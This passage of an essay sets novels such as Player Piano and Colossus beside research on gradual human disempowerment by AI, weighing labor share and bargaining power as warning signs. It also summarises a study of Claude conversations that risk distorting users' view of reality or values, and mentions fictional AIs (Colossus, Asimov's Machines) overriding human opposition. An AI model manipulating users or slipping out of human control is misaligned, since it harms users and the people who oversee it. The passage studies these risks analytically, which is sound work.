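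Fiction can suggest reasons for such a failure that a historian might look for elsewhere, but it can't show how likely the failure is, since Vonnegut could have let the rebels win. In each story, people resist after they have lost whatever would have made resistance effective. The Ilium rebels attack machines because they have no work to withhold. The Society for Humanity has powerful members, but if Calvin is right, the Machines take whatever they do into account. Forbin's colleagues are brave and well organized, but they have nothing left to threaten Colossus with.

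A crude calculation suggests that opposition would be most effective when AI has displaced half the workforce. Suppose a successful movement needs both people with a grievance and people whose absence from work would hurt. If AI has displaced a fraction d of the workforce, the first group is d and the second is 1 − d. Their product, d × (1 − d), peaks at 0.25 when d is one half and is only 0.09 when d is one tenth or nine tenths. On this model, Jedlička is right to expect serious conflict in the middle of the process, and Kulveit and colleagues are right to expect little near the end. But this requires people with jobs to help people without them. Most of Vonnegut's engineers do not, and Jedlička expects "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on AI, to defend it.

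In the real world, opposition to AI has begun while most people still have jobs. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) includes a photograph of a march against AI in San Francisco on July 11, 2026, and argues that managing the risks will mean confronting the industry's concentrated power. Jedlička lists hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt companies' training data, and the 2023 contract in which American screenwriters won rules on AI. The screenwriters had an advantage that nobody in Homestead has, because the studios could not yet make films without them.

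He adds that expecting a powerful AI may change society before the AI exists, as people act to speed it up or stop it. He calls this a "social singularity". A prediction of disempowerment could then defeat itself, as a forecast of traffic jams can empty a road. But a warning may not be enough, since Vonnegut's managers also had one in Norbert Wiener's predictions. Paul quotes them in a speech, and Katharine compliments him on it.

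### What current figures can show

If people's influence depends on the need for their work, pay might give an early sign of trouble. The usual measure is labor's share, the part of gross domestic product that goes to workers as pay and benefits. Kulveit and colleagues put it at about 60 percent.

If AI were starting to replace workers, labor's share of income would probably fall. But a fall wouldn't show that AI was the cause, because anything that raises profits faster than pay lowers the share. It would also be a poor measure of how workers are doing. If total income tripled from 100 to 300 while pay doubled from 50 to 100, labor's share would fall from a half to a third, although workers had twice as much money. The share also wouldn't change if half of all workers lost their jobs and employers doubled the pay of the other half.

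Bargaining power is even harder to infer from such a figure. A highly automated factory might spend 2 percent of its budget on five technicians and shut down within a day if they walked out. The government wages of the road menders in *Player Piano* would count toward labor's share, but losing their work would hardly affect the economy.

In Amodei's farming example, as machines take over more of a job, the people who do the remaining part can become more valuable, until machines do that part too. When 99 percent of a job is automated, one worker can support a hundred times her previous output, and her employer may pay her very well. A stable labor share is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks, since it might hold until shortly before workers are no longer needed.

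Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, such as how many major corporate decisions AI makes and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to follow. A tax office could add a simple one, the proportion of government revenue that depends on people having jobs. No single measure would settle the matter, but steady movement in several would be harder to explain away than a fall in labor's share alone.

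*Who's in Charge?* (2026) measures something different. It searches 1.5 million conversations between people and Anthropic's model Claude for exchanges that risk distorting someone's picture of reality or leading them to judge or act against their own values. It doesn't count deferring to Claude as disempowerment by itself. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, a low rate that could still mean up to a thousand cases in every million conversations.

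The study links its findings to Kulveit's argument through competition. Before people compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If these teams are more efficient but tend to produce work that reflects human values less well, they may displace people who work alone, and the economy will come to reflect human values less well too. A low rate of harmful conversations would not rule out the rest of Kulveit's argument. An accountant could have only helpful conversations with an AI and still lose her job because her firm no longer needs her.

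### Resemblance and influence

The main text of Kulveit's paper cites none of the three stories, though readers who know *Player Piano* may suspect that the researchers had read it too. Jedlička doesn't cite them either, although his two hostile blocs of AI loyalists and radicals would fit into Vonnegut's Ilium. Samuel Butler, whom Wiener also took seriously, is the only early imaginative writer on thinking machines in Jedlička's references.

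A missing citation is weak evidence against influence, since researchers rarely credit a novel they read at school. But the resemblance could have arisen without influence. Anyone who asks what happens to workers when machines can do their jobs will soon ask who still has to listen to those workers. Vonnegut came to that question after watching engineers at General Electric, and Kulveit and colleagues could easily have come to it by thinking about language models.

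The best evidence of influence is in Amodei's essay, published in January 2026. Its section on jobs and wealth is headed "Player piano", very probably an allusion to the novel, though the section's main text doesn't mention Vonnegut. Amodei argues there that democracy rests on the economy needing the population as a whole, and that without this need democracy's "implicit social contract" may stop working. He says that others have already written about this, so he may have taken only the heading from the novel.

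Another of Amodei's worries is closer to the book. AI seems to be advancing from weaker to stronger ability across many kinds of work at once. He therefore fears that it will displace people according to their general intellectual ability, which retraining can't easily change, and leave them as an unemployed or badly paid "underclass". In Carlsbad Caverns, EPICAC XIV calculates the IQ that separates useful people from useless ones. Amodei expects the market to separate people in a similar way without anyone calculating a cutoff.
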